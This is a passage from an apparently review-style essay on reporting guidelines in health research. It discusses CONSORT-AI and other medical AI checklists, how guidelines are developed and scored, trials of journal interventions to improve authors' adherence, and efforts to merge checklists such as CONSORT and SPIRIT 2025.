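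In a drug trial, it is enough to describe which patients were eligible. In a trial of software that reads scans, a patient may meet every criterion and still have an image too poor for the software to use. If the investigators exclude such patients without reporting it, the software will look more reliable than it would in an ordinary hospital. CONSORT-AI therefore has one item on the eligibility of patients and another on the eligibility of the data. There would have been no reason to include the second item in a general checklist.

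But specific items reflect the technology their authors had in mind. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most medical AI in 2020 was for detection, diagnosis and triage, and that this probably influenced their choice of items. Item 19, on performance errors, suits a program that looks for skin cancer, because a missed cancer is plainly an error. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that gives a patient vague but harmless advice.

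Reviewers who checked 65 published trials against CONSORT-AI struggled to define an error in AI-delivered counselling and rehabilitation. They also found it hard to separate the item on the eligibility of data from the one on handling poor-quality data, so items can overlap even within a single extension.

Of the 26 guidelines in the 2024 review, 12 were for individual medical fields, and all 12 concerned research at earlier stages than a clinical trial. The reviewers warned that fields with similar uses of AI could end up with several guidelines on the same topic, and suggested organising guidelines by type of data instead. Dermatologists and radiologists, for example, both need to report how they obtained and prepared their images, so they could share much of that guidance.

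Some developers have gone further and written checklists for any kind of study. One is REFORMS, which covers research that uses machine learning in all disciplines. Silva and colleagues think such checklists are broader but have less methodological depth, and that neither approach solves the problem of coverage. They also note that researchers have no accepted way to decide which instrument to use when.

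Judging by the item counts, specific guidance can be short. The nine specialty checklists that Zrubka and colleagues examined averaged about 28 items, not far below the 33 of the general AI checklists. CONSORT-AI added only 14 items to its parent checklist, and just one of them repeats an entry in CONSORT 2025. Much of the length of a specialty checklist may therefore come from restating general items. An extension can leave those items out, but it then depends on a document that somebody else may renumber. A standalone checklist avoids that problem, but anyone who has to complete it alongside another checklist must repeat some of the work.

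## How guidelines are made and why their quality varies

*Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines* (Moher, Schulz and colleagues, 2010) sets out the usual steps for writing a reporting guideline. Developers show that a guideline is needed, review the literature, draft a list of items, run a Delphi survey, hold a consensus meeting, try the result on users, publish it with an explanation document, and later update it. This advice comes mainly from its authors' experience as developers, as Schlussel and colleagues point out, so nobody has shown that these steps produce better checklists than other methods would.

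The audit of 262 guidelines shows how many teams reported taking most of these steps.

| Step | Did it | Did not | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified the guideline | 242 (92%) | 20 (8%) | 0 |
| Reviewed the literature | 137 (52%) | 45 (17%) | 80 (31%) |
| Drafted a preliminary list of items | 125 (48%) | 46 (18%) | 91 (35%) |
| Ran a Delphi survey | 77 (29%) | 79 (30%) | 106 (40%) |
| Held a consensus meeting | 154 (59%) | 28 (11%) | 80 (31%) |
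| Piloted the items or sought outside feedback | 77 (29%) | 66 (25%) | 119 (45%) |
| Gave an example of good reporting for every item | 71 (27%) | 191 (73%) | 0 |

These percentages come from the counts in the audit's tables. The abstract has higher figures for four steps (56% for the literature, 33% for surveys, 42% for piloting or feedback and 30% for examples), and two percentages in the tables do not match the counts beside them.

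The "unclear" column is large because many developers of reporting guidelines did not describe their own methods. The 29% for Delphi surveys is therefore a minimum, and the true share could be as high as 70%.

### From a gap to a checklist

The case for a guideline should rest on evidence that papers leave something out. For example, Moher and colleagues note that 41 of 80 trials and reviews that a journal had summarised for family doctors described the treatment inadequately. The auditors were less strict and counted any reasoning as a justification for a guideline.

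Developers should also check whether a suitable checklist already exists. In *Methodology and reporting quality of reporting guidelines*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2015) examined 60 guidelines published from 2010 onwards and found that the developers of only 22 had identified relevant earlier ones. This probably explains some of the overlap between checklists.

Developers can learn from the literature which omissions are common and which of them hide bias, such as failing to report allocation concealment. They then draft a long list for the experts to cut. The drafts in the audit had a median of 32 items, and the longest had 350. Of the 125 teams that mentioned a draft, only 24 gave their criteria for including an item. Almost any fact about a study interests somebody, and a team without criteria has no good grounds for refusing an item that a member wants.

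In a Delphi survey, the experts answer separately, so a senior professor can't persuade the others. The rounds are supposed to continue until the group agrees, but most teams in the audit that ran a survey used two or three rounds, and all 11 guidelines in the 2015 sample that stated an end point had stopped after a fixed number. Some developers set a rule for keeping an item, such as a median score of eight or more in the final round. Of the 60 teams, 38 said that they had reached consensus, but Wang and colleagues did not find one that defined the word. It can mean that nearly everyone on the panel wanted an item, or only that the item was still on the list when the survey ended.

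The result of the consensus meeting depends on who attends. Where there was a meeting, developers most often listed researchers as participants (107 of 154 guidelines), followed by clinicians (65) and journal editors (61). Policymakers, funders, regulators and patients rarely took part. Experienced researchers know what other researchers need in order to repeat a study, but may not notice that an item's wording will confuse a junior doctor writing her first paper.

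A pilot could catch that problem, because people outside the group have to use the draft on real papers. The 77 in the table overstates the number of pilots, since 44 of those teams only asked outsiders for comments. Just 33 (13%) reported a pilot.

Most of the audited guidelines had no examples of good reporting for any item. For 171 of the 262 guidelines, a publisher, society or other owner kept full copyright, so authors may need permission to reproduce a checklist that a journal asks them to submit with the manuscript.

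The auditors did not record plans for updates. In the 2015 sample, 15 of the 60 teams had updated their guideline or planned to.

The money and time required are one likely reason so many teams skip steps. Only half of the guidelines in the audit reported funding, and the two teams in the 2015 sample that gave a development time had taken two and three years. Some teams may also not know of the advice, since only 9 of the 60 in that sample referred to it. Those nine did better on the core steps but still dealt poorly with feedback and criticism. Schlussel and colleagues also found weaknesses in some guidelines that cite the advice, and suggest that developers may find it unclear, want to work faster, or believe that their own method is more rigorous.

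### Scoring the development process

A count of steps does not show how well a team carried them out. To judge that, some reviewers use AGREE II (Appraisal of Guidelines for Research and Evaluation), which has 23 questions in six domains. Raters mark each question from 1 to 7. The domain called "rigour of development" has eight questions, on matters such as how the developers searched for evidence, whether outside experts reviewed the draft, and whether there is a procedure for updating it. A formula turns the raters' marks into a percentage for each domain:

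Domain score = (obtained − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum) × 100

Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, used the tool on 27 guidelines for medical AI, with four raters. For rigour, the lowest possible total is 8 questions × 4 raters × 1 point, or 32, and the highest is 8 × 4 × 7, or 224. MINIMAR, a 2020 checklist of the minimum information to report about medical AI, got 67 points:

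(67 − 32) ÷ (224 − 32) × 100 = 18.2%

If the minimum were not subtracted, MINIMAR would score 30% of the 224 points, and a guideline with the worst possible mark on every question would still score 14%.

MINIMAR had the lowest rigour score of the 27 guidelines. DECIDE-AI, the guideline for early clinical tests of decision-support software, scored 100%, with all 224 points. Twelve guidelines scored above 95% and seven below 50%, with few in between. The four raters agreed closely in every domain, with intraclass correlations above 0.88 (1 would be perfect agreement).

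However, close agreement does not make AGREE II the right tool. Its developers built it for clinical practice guidelines, which recommend treatments to doctors. One of the rigour questions is whether a guideline's developers considered the health benefits, side effects and risks of their recommendations. A checklist for writing papers has no side effects in that sense. DECIDE-AI could reach 100% only with a 7 from all four raters on this question, so they must have reinterpreted it.

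The mismatch also affects what Vinay and colleagues count as a weakness. They list a limitation of TRIPOD-AI, the AI version of the reporting guideline for prediction models: it does not clearly present the options for managing the patient's condition, which a reporting guideline has no reason to do. Yet the raters gave it full marks for clarity of presentation, the domain that includes this criterion.

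There are smaller problems too. AGREE II has four questions on applicability and two on editorial independence, but the published scores for those domains can be reproduced only by assuming three for each. The rigour scores use the correct number, eight. Among the 27, TRIPOD-AI is referenced by a 2021 protocol, which describes a plan for a guideline, and PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging bias. The sample includes only open-access articles in English, so it may not represent all medical AI guidelines.

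A low score can also result from a short article. If developers consulted outside experts but did not mention it, raters cannot give them credit for it.

AGREE II scores cannot show whether careful development leads to better papers. Vinay and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine adherence. They did compare the scores with online attention, such as mentions on social media, and found that attention correlated moderately with rigour (0.42). But online attention does not show that researchers use a checklist, and CLEAR, the radiomics checklist, scored 99% for rigour with almost no attention. Only 18 of the 262 guidelines in the audit came with a plan to evaluate their impact. A high rigour score is a reason to think that a checklist reflects more than its developers' private opinions, but researchers may still ignore it.

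### Grades and tiers

Other reviewers have used simpler grades for the consensus process. In the 2024 review of 26 medical AI guidelines, nine were "comprehensive", meaning that the developers described a structured process, such as a Delphi survey, with several experts and other relevant groups. Six were "collaborative", meaning that the developers had apparently used a formal procedure with several experts but gave no details. The other eleven were "expert-led", because they showed no sign of a consensus procedure, left out relevant groups, or did not clearly explain how they were developed.

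For 17 of the 26 guidelines, readers therefore cannot tell how the developers reached agreement. Guidelines for clinical trials did best, with four of six graded comprehensive, compared with five of the 20 for earlier stages of research. Like AGREE II, the grades have the weakness of depending on how well a team describes its process, so a team that worked carefully but described its work badly would count as expert-led.

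Silva and colleagues sorted their 69 instruments and policies into four tiers.

| Tier | Contents | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guidelines in EQUATOR's catalogue with a documented consensus process | 20 | CONSORT-AI |
| 2 | Peer-reviewed consensus frameworks that do not meet every condition for tier 1 | 12 | CLEAR for dermatology |
| 3 | Preliminary or proposed checklists | 12 | MINIMAR |
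| 4 | Policies of publishers, institutions and regulators | 25 | World Health Organization guidance on large AI models |

More than half of the 69 guidelines are in the bottom two tiers. Silva and colleagues warn against treating unequal instruments as interchangeable, which they call "epistemic conflation". They give the example of papers that cite CONSORT-AI, which went through several Delphi rounds with more than 50 experts, alongside a preliminary checklist from the *Korean Journal of Anesthesiology*, as authors often do. Readers who give both the same weight can mistake a growing number of checklists for growing agreement about what to report.

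The tiers describe a document's maturity and authority and are explicitly not a measure of quality. On AGREE II, the anaesthesiology checklist, which two statistics experts wrote, scored 79% for rigour, while CLAIM, the medical imaging checklist, scored 29% despite being in tier 1. Part of that gap may come from a difference in versions, because the AGREE II raters assessed CLAIM as published in 2020 and the tier also covers a 2024 update. Still, an author who chose by tier would sometimes pick a different checklist from one who chose by score.

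Being listed in EQUATOR's catalogue does not indicate quality either. The catalogue includes MINIMAR and CAIR, both tier 3 checklists, and CAIR scored 43% for rigour.

### Whether raters read the items the same way

Even a checklist developed carefully over a long time can contain items that two people understand differently. Hurkmans, Bibault and colleagues tested this in *Assessment of bias in scoring of AI-based radiotherapy segmentation and planning studies* (2024), with papers about AI that outlines structures on scans or plans radiation treatment. They used TRIPOD and PROBAST, a tool for judging the risk of bias in prediction studies. Through a Delphi process, they dropped eight irrelevant items and reworded others to suit AI. Two groups of three tried out the checklists on two papers, and the team then removed sub-questions and subjective words and added scoring instructions. The raters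 then scored ten papers on the remaining 61 items.

The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and around 0 if they agree about as often as they would by chance. Kappa was not statistically significant for 41 of the 61 items. It was significant but below 0.4 for 18 items, and significant at 0.4 or more for only two.

In *AID-RT*, a paper proposing a model card for radiotherapy, Barragán-Montero, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues (2026) summarise this result by saying that the six raters agreed no better than chance. They blame ambiguous wording and questions that combine several points. The summary is too sweeping, even though Hurkmans is a co-author. It is wrong for the 20 items with significant agreement, and it may be wrong for some others, because ten papers are too few to detect modest agreement reliably.

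Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every paper gets the same mark. Suppose two raters each mark nine out of ten papers as adequate but fail different papers. They agree on eight of the ten. If each had assigned nine passes and one failure at random, they would be expected to agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so their kappa is slightly below zero.

Even so, this is a poor result for specialists who had edited the items, and people new to the checklists would probably do worse. Raters have had trouble with PROBAST elsewhere. In *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* (2023), six raters used it on 20 studies before training and 22 afterwards. The investigators concluded that agreement is low without targeted guidance, and called for intensive training and subject-specific decision rules.

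Raters can agree much better when they have such rules. *APPRAISE-AI Tool for Quantitative Evaluation of AI Studies for Clinical Decision Support* (2023) introduced an instrument designed for scoring, and its raters reached an intraclass correlation of 0.91 for overall scores and at least 0.74 for every item. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (2026), two reviewers split the CONSORT-AI items into smaller questions. They marked an item as reported if a paper satisfied all of its questions and as partly reported if it satisfied only some. Their kappa was 0.81.

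These studies used different statistics, papers and raters, so their figures are not directly comparable. But they suggest that much of the disagreement arises when raters have to decide how much detail is enough. More specific questions might reduce it. For example, an item on the AI system's version could be split into one question about whether the paper gives the version and another about whether the version changed during the trial.

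Authors have the same difficulty when they fill in the checklist. If specialists can't agree whether a paper covers an item, the paper's author can hardly know how much to write. Developers could find many of these items before publishing the checklist by asking several people to score the same few papers with a draft.

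## Whether authors follow guidelines, and what makes them

A good checklist improves a paper only if the author acts on it. For that, a journal usually has to endorse the guideline, require authors to submit a completed checklist, and have someone compare it with the manuscript. Researchers have studied each of these steps, some in randomised trials. Endorsing a guideline and requiring a completed checklist seem to achieve little by themselves. Comparing the checklist with the manuscript has had better but uneven results.

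### Endorsement

*Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (2018) defines endorsement as anything from a supportive editorial to a compulsory checklist. A study that compares endorsing journals with others may therefore group together journals that only recommend a guideline and journals that require a completed checklist.

In *Relation of completeness of reporting of health research to journals' endorsement of reporting guidelines* (2014), Stevens, Shamseer and colleagues looked for every study since 1990 that had used a guideline to assess published papers. They could examine nine guidelines but had figures to analyse for only seven, each from a few studies. They concluded that there was too little evidence to tell whether a journal's endorsement of a guideline is related to complete reporting. EQUATOR's catalogue had 191 entries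 when their main search ended in October 2011, so most guidelines had no evidence.

The evidence is better for CONSORT. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) examined 27 outcomes based on CONSORT's early checklists. Trial reports were modestly more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT, but many reports still had gaps.

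Endorsement may not explain even this association, because journals choose whether to endorse. A journal with more staff and stricter editors may be more likely both to adopt a guideline and to insist on full reports. *Family medicine journals' endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* (2024) describes an early comparison in which trial reports improved more between 1994 and 1998 at three journals that adopted CONSORT (the BMJ, JAMA and the Lancet) than at the New England Journal of Medicine, which did not. With only one journal for comparison, other causes are hard to rule out.

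Endorsement can also change what authors claim more than what they report. *Reporting preclinical anesthesia study (REPEAT)* (2019) compared 41 articles from two anaesthesia journals that endorsed guidelines for preclinical research with 241 articles from two that did not. In the endorsing journals, 59% of articles stated that the authors had used a reporting guideline, against 0.8% in the others. But reporting of most items did not differ significantly. Authors in the endorsing journals gave the total number of animals more often, and the method of random assignment less often.

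Fewer journals require a guideline. Of 43 family medicine journals in the 2024 survey, only six required authors to follow CONSORT.

### A form that nobody checks

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether telling authors to complete a checklist improved their compliance with ARRIVE, a guideline for reporting animal experiments. The researchers randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE either to normal handling or to an email telling authors that they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, with a page number for each item. Authors who did not reply got a second request, but their papers went ahead even if they ignored that too. Nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts at any stage. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial,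 and the trained assessors did not know which of the 672 accepted papers had been subject to the request.

Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 301 had a completed form, but the papers in that group hardly differed from the others. No paper in either group covered all 38 parts of the guideline, and the typical paper in each group covered fewer than 40% of the parts that applied to it. The only significant improvement was in details of animal husbandry, such as lighting, temperature and food, which were reported in 74% of papers in the checklist group and 52% in the other. About 19% of papers in each group reported whether the people assessing the results knew which treatment an animal had received. This pattern makes sense if authors add whatever is easy to add. Adding a sentence about lighting takes a minute, but reporting that the assessment was not blinded draws attention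 to a weakness.

The checklist may have had a small effect that the trial could not confirm. Papers in the checklist group did slightly better on 29 of the 38 parts and worse on only 6. The trial was designed to detect large changes in single items, such as a rise from 30% to 50%, because Hair and colleagues thought only an effect that large would justify the extra work for authors. Manuscripts also took longer to reach an academic editor when the journal requested the checklist, typically 13 days instead of 9.

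Requiring a form and checking it are different interventions. If a journal only requires the form, a paper improves only when the author notices a gap while filling it in and decides to revise a manuscript that seemed finished. The author can also cite a page that barely mentions an item, without consequence. A checker reads the paper independently, can tell the author exactly what is missing, and gives the editor a reason to hold the paper back. If PLOS ONE had only counted forms here, it could have reported over 90% compliance even though its papers had barely changed.

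### Who does the checking

Trials of checking manuscripts against reporting guidelines have had mixed results, perhaps because the checkers differed in skill and in how seriously they took the job. *Effect of using report guidelines during peer review on final manuscript quality* (2011), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes a masked randomised trial by Cobo, Cortés and colleagues. They gave some manuscripts an additional review based on guidelines such as CONSORT and STROBE, the guideline for observational studies. These manuscripts improved moderately, but their authors had trouble meeting high standards so late in their research. EASE recommends that authors learn the requirements before starting a study.

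Some of the same researchers had already tried two simpler changes. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (2007), Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues tested adding a statistician to the clinical reviewers, suggesting checklists to those reviewers, and doing both. They found that adding a statistician improved reporting. The benefit of checklists is less certain. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review of biomedical journals* (2016) pooled two trials by this team, covering 152 manuscripts, in which reviewers used checklists. It estimated that checklists improved quality by 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.61), so they may have had no effect or helped considerably.

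Asking the usual peer reviewers to look for particular items may not improve reporting, though it costs a journal nothing extra. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested this with 421 manuscripts in the two trials of *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness in Published Articles* and saw no improvement in the published articles. A reminder does not ensure that a busy reviewer will look for the item, or that the editor will insist on it. Many reviewers may not get a reminder at all. In *Are Peer Reviewers Encouraged to Use Reporting Guidelines?* (2012), Hirst and Altman found that only 46% of 41 sets of instructions to reviewers mentioned reporting guidelines.

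The journal BMJ Open tried a more demanding check, described in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting of randomised trials* (2020). An expert on CONSORT used the author's checklist to look for eight core items in the manuscript, then wrote a report asking for whatever was missing, which the author received with the peer reviews. The trial had only 24 manuscripts, of which 18 went back to their authors for revision. Although 19 of the 24 needed at least one CONSORT extension, the expert checked only the eight core items, so the trial could not show whether checking also works for extensions.

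Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, reviewed earlier trials and judged that the most promising interventions gave authors extra review and feedback. Their own trial showed how much work this takes. Two experts assessed each manuscript, then needed an average of at least an hour per manuscript to settle their disagreements. When Hair and colleagues began their trial, PLOS ONE was receiving enough submissions to publish about 5,000 papers on animal experiments a year, so even one hour on each would have taken 5,000 hours a year.

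### Help before the paper is finished

Authors may find it easier to include a fact in a first draft than to add it to a manuscript their co-authors have approved. Three trials tested different kinds of help at different stages of writing.

In *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting of randomised trials*, Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016) tested a tool for authors revising their manuscripts. They recruited 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a checklist. Authors described their trial on a website, which randomly gave them either a single checklist combining CONSORT with the relevant extensions, or only a tool for drawing the flow diagram. Assessors then scored the revised manuscripts on ten important CONSORT items that authors often report badly, plus five for each extension. The combined checklist made no clear difference, which the team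 suggests may be partly because it did not explain how to report each item.

*Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial report* (Barnes, Boutron and colleagues, 2015) describes COBWEB, a trial of a tool that helps authors as they write. In it, 41 master's and doctoral students each had four hours to write the methods of a real trial, in six parts, from its protocol. For three parts, chosen at random, the student saw the relevant CONSORT items, a list of the facts to include and an example of good reporting. For the other three, the student saw only an empty text box. The parts written with prompts were much more complete, though reporting of blinding and outcomes did not improve significantly.

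Struthers and colleagues then tested early help under ordinary conditions. They sent authors who were starting to write up a study either a Word template with the guideline's items under each heading or just a recommendation to use the right guideline. All participants knew that experts would check their manuscripts. The team planned for 206 authors, but 130 joined, and it could analyse only 37 manuscripts.

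The table compares the three trials with the trial of the ARRIVE form. It gives medians for ARRIVE and means for the others, and shows the COBWEB scores, originally out of ten, as percentages.

| Trial | Help given | Papers analysed | Completeness with help | Completeness without | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | Request for a form, unchecked | 672 | 36.8% to 39.5% across both groups, higher with the form | See left | 2.7 (not given) |
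| Hopewell and colleagues | Combined checklist at revision | 197 | 51% | 47% | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| Struthers and colleagues | Template at the start of writing | 37 | 57% | 50% | 7 (−5 to 18) |
| Barnes and colleagues | Prompts while writing | 41 | 71% | 50% | 21 (15 to 27) |

Each team scored different items, so scores can be compared only within a trial. The COBWEB result is the only clear success, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The students had the protocol in front of them and no other task, and they got credit for noting that a fact was missing from the protocol. COBWEB was also compared with no guidance, whereas the control group in the template trial got a recommendation and links. The template trial was too small to rule out either a useful benefit or no benefit.

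Scores also depend heavily on how items are marked. When Struthers and colleagues counted partly reported items as reported, the averages rose from 57% to 75% and from 50% to 71%, a far larger change than the template made.

### Why trials of medical AI score well without citing the guideline

Reviewers have checked the reports of 65 randomised trials of medical AI against CONSORT-AI, an extension of CONSORT 2010 published in September 2020. The checklist has 51 items, 37 from CONSORT 2010 and 14 specific to AI, and the median report covered 90% of them. Yet only 10 reports stated that the authors had used CONSORT-AI, and 41 named no reporting guideline. Of the 52 journals that published the trials, two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it.

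These results are compatible for several reasons. Most of the 51 items are from a checklist that trial investigators have known for years and that 28 of the journals required. Authors would also include some of the AI items without being asked. Every report described what the AI was for and what it produced, since a paper about an AI tool would make little sense otherwise. Some authors may also have used CONSORT-AI without saying so.

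An average of 90% can also hide the most important omissions. Only 20% of the reports gave the algorithm's version, 31% explained how to get the full protocol, and 42% stated whether others could access the AI or its code. A report that omits only these three items still covers 48 of the 51, or 94%.

Reports that cited CONSORT-AI had a median coverage of 96%, compared with 84% for those that named no guideline. Five of the 10 reports that cited it covered all 14 AI items, but only one of the other 55 did. The guideline may well have prompted authors to add the less obvious facts. But authors were not randomly assigned to use it, and those who look up a specialised extension are probably more careful to begin with.

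Journals that required CONSORT 2010 also published more complete reports, with a median of 92% against 82% in other journals. Only two trials appeared in journals that required CONSORT-AI, so their median of 100% is weak evidence that the requirement improves reporting.

These scores are high for health research. Another review, from 2018, gathered 124 studies of adherence, 87.9% of which had found it suboptimal. By a strict standard, adherence in the AI trials is suboptimal too, since only two of the 65 covered every item.

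*Artificial intelligence in clinical medicine* (Morone, De Angelis and colleagues, 2025) examined 161 systematic reviews of medical AI and found that 77% followed PRISMA, the general guideline for systematic reviews, or its version for scoping reviews. It also checked whether the reviews classified the AI studies by input data, type of model, method of training and measures of performance. Most reviews (84.5%) classified the type of model, but only 25.6% classified the method of training, and 15.5% covered all four.

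However, Morone and colleagues made up the four items themselves, adding another checklist as a stopgap until an AI version of PRISMA was ready, and had not yet validated them. The gaps in the reviews are real, but the percentages measure how often authors happened to report the items before the checklist existed, not how often they followed a guideline.

### What authors say

Trials show whether an intervention worked but seldom why authors ignored it. *What influences whether researchers adhere to healthcare reporting guidelines successfully?* (Harwood, Albury and colleagues, 2026) combines 18 qualitative studies in which researchers described using guidelines, and sorts the findings into 12 themes. The studies used interviews, focus groups, writing tasks and open survey questions. The synthesis appeared in July 2026, but its searches date from December 2021 and January 2022, so it does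 not cover experience with the guidelines for generative AI or with chatbots as writing tools.

Some researchers complained that guidelines take time to read and apply, and that following them can push manuscripts over journals' word limits. One author who had completed a checklist for a trial of online health care agreed that it had improved the manuscript, but found the effort "considerably greater than the degree of improvement". Others thought the guidelines were worth the time. Researchers who used guidelines to plan a study or write a first draft tended to describe them as a habit, while those who encountered the checklist at submission were more likely to call it arduous.

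Some researchers fill in the checklist without ever opening the explanation document, so they miss its examples and may mistake a flexible recommendation for a rigid rule. Others misunderstand an item without realising it, so a checklist completed in good faith can still be wrong. Users of SQUIRE, a guideline for reports on improving health care, said they had fully applied one item, but their writing showed that they had often understood it differently from its developers.

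The interviews and surveys also help explain why a checklist changes so little when nobody verifies it. One researcher had never known an editor or reviewer to challenge a claim that a paper met all the STROBE criteria, and called the checklist "additional administrative busywork". Journals can even work against their own policies. Some acupuncture trial authors reported that editors or peer reviewers had asked them to cut much of the text they had added to follow a guideline.

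Harwood and colleagues think that relying on enforcement alone is short-sighted, because developers could fix many of the problems by testing their guidelines with users. Harwood has since worked on redesigning guidelines. The synthesis is based on what researchers remember and believe, and cannot show how much each complaint affects their papers. Most participants whose location was known came from Western countries, and all but one of the synthesis's authors are affiliated with the EQUATOR Network.

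### Whether the number of guidelines is to blame

One of the 12 themes in the synthesis by Harwood and colleagues is that having to use several guidelines multiplies complexity and costs. Little evidence supports this directly. The complaint that several extensions can apply to a single study comes from one survey about STROBE, in which 203 of 1,015 researchers answered the open questions. Participants in a survey about PRISMA wanted related guidelines to share terms and a structure, and one objected that the draft had already sent readers to two other documents by item 7. Harwood and colleagues also had to deal with two guidelines when reporting their synthesis, because a journal editor made them switch from the one they had chosen.

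None of the trials described above varied the number of guidelines while keeping everything else the same. WebCONSORT comes closest, because its checklist combined several documents, but its control group had no checklist. The team suggested that the combined list might have been too long for authors. If so, it should have helped less in trials that needed extensions than in trials that needed only CONSORT. The estimated benefit was 3 percentage points in both cases, though with wide margins of error.

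WebCONSORT provides evidence that authors struggle to choose between guidelines. For nearly a quarter of the manuscripts, they selected an extension that did not apply or missed one that did. The website offered only six extensions, and authors choosing from the many more that now exist would probably make more mistakes. The team also had to exclude 39% of the manuscripts, mostly because they were not reports of randomised trials, even though journal staff had invited their authors to take part. Shortening the list of guidelines would not help someone who cannot identify the study's design.

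The template trial's team had planned to combine several guidelines in one document, but gave up because the templates became "too long and unwieldy" and because copyright prevented the use of some extensions. This suggests a practical limit to how much one document can hold, but the trial did not measure what authors do when they reach that limit.

Poor reporting was common before guidelines multiplied, which is also evidence against blaming their number for most of it. Among 616 trials indexed in December 2006, when there were only a few dozen guidelines, 75% of reports did not describe how the investigators had concealed the allocation. Trial reporting has improved since, while the number of guidelines has grown many times over. That doesn't show that the growth was harmless, because reporting might have improved faster with fewer guidelines.

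David Moher, who helped set up the EQUATOR Network, raised the possibility of "reporting guideline inflation" in 2018 and said it needed serious thought. He also compared guidelines with drugs and argued for more caution about recommending them without evidence that they work. That evidence still covers only a few guidelines. The argument that the growing number of guidelines itself lowers adherence is based on what authors say and on inference from the work involved, such as the 99 entries that three checklists produce for one chatbot trial.

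A direct test would randomly assign authors reporting similar trials to use CONSORT alone, CONSORT with separate extensions, or one combined checklist, then score the same core items in every paper. If authors reported the core items less well when they also had to use the extensions, the extra documents would be the likely cause. If they reported the core items just as well and the specialised items better, the extensions would be worth the extra work, at least in that setting.

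## How health research has tried to reduce the number of checklists

In 2015 a peer reviewer of a new guideline extension, for studies that use routinely collected data, asked, "How many more unenforceable proclamations and checklists do we need?" The editors of PLOS Medicine quoted the complaint in *From Checklists to Tools* (2015). EQUATOR's catalogue then had 284 entries, fewer than half as many as now. Some guideline developers and editors have responded to such complaints by trying to merge guidelines or restrict new ones. Others have tried to make the existing guidelines less work to use, without reducing their number.

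### Merging guidelines

CONSORT began as a merger. In 1994 two groups of methodologists, trial investigators and editors separately published similar advice on reporting randomised trials. According to Harwood, in *Refining reporting guidelines using behaviour change theory*, the deputy editor of the journal JAMA suggested that they meet, and in 1996 they combined their recommendations. Both groups had agreed to the result, so neither had a reason to keep promoting its own list.

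The 2025 updates of CONSORT and SPIRIT, the guideline for trial protocols, were a more limited merger. The two executive groups met in Oxford in January 2020 and decided to merge because their guidelines overlapped and the groups promoted them in similar ways. They kept two checklists but revised them together, with one Delphi survey of 317 people and one consensus meeting of 30 experts, and replaced their two websites with one. The table combines the changes to CONSORT listed by Hopewell and colleagues with the changes to SPIRIT listed in *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025).

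| Change | CONSORT 2025 | SPIRIT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items added | 7 | 2 |
| Items revised | 3 | 5 |
| Items deleted | 1 | 3 |
| Items merged into others | 0 | 2 |
| Items in the new checklist | 30 | 34 |

Some of the deletions removed little content. CONSORT's item on whether the findings apply elsewhere became part of the item on limitations, and a new item on trial monitoring replaced SPIRIT's item on auditing.

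The shared wording probably saves authors more work. Item 22 of SPIRIT and item 18 of CONSORT, both on allocation concealment, now differ only in tense. Of the 21 entries in CONSORT's methods section, 20 have a direct counterpart in SPIRIT. The exception is changes made after the trial began, which nobody can describe in advance. An investigator who wrote a complete protocol can therefore reuse much of it in the final report by changing "will be" to "was" and correcting whatever changed.

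Moher and colleagues explain that the executive also added items from other guidelines to reduce the work for authors. It chose extensions with items relevant to all trials (harms and outcomes) or to many (non-drug treatments), along with TIDieR, a separate checklist for describing treatments. In CONSORT, the harms extension influenced five entries, including a new one on how investigators defined and assessed harms. A new item on how staff actually delivered the treatment came from TIDieR and the extension for non-drug treatments.

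However, the executive did not retire the extensions it had drawn on. It advises authors to keep using existing extensions for now, including those for harms, outcomes and non-drug treatments. Authors who do so answer some of the same questions about harms twice, once for CONSORT 2025 and again for an extension written for CONSORT 2010.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the extensions for now, because the executive absorbed only their most important items into CONSORT, and withdrawing the extensions at once would have removed the rest. But the merger will save the intended work only if the developers later cut whatever CONSORT now covers from each extension or withdraw it altogether.

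It is too early to say whether the merger has improved reporting. *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* applied the CONSORT 2025 checklist to trials published in a Korean nursing journal from 2011 to 2024, before the checklist existed. Its scores could serve as a baseline. Chan and colleagues cite reviews that found more complete protocols after SPIRIT first appeared in 2013, but this is evidence about having a guideline for protocols, not about merging two guidelines.

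### A merger that added a checklist

The CREMLS checklist is a clearer failure to reduce the number of checklists, although its developers did careful work. In *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Modeling Studies*, Klement and El Emam (2023) aimed to combine the existing guidelines for machine learning studies into one set. They thought that having so many made it hard for researchers to choose one and for journals to set consistent requirements.

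Klement and El Emam started with 192 articles and kept 27 guidelines. Two raters scored each guideline on nine criteria, such as whether its developers had reviewed the literature and run a Delphi survey. Seventeen guidelines scored at or above the median. Klement and El Emam pooled the items from those 17, removed the ones outside their scope, and sent the result to 11 members of a journal's editorial board for comment. One of the two researchers then tried the checklist on six published papers. The final version had 37 items.

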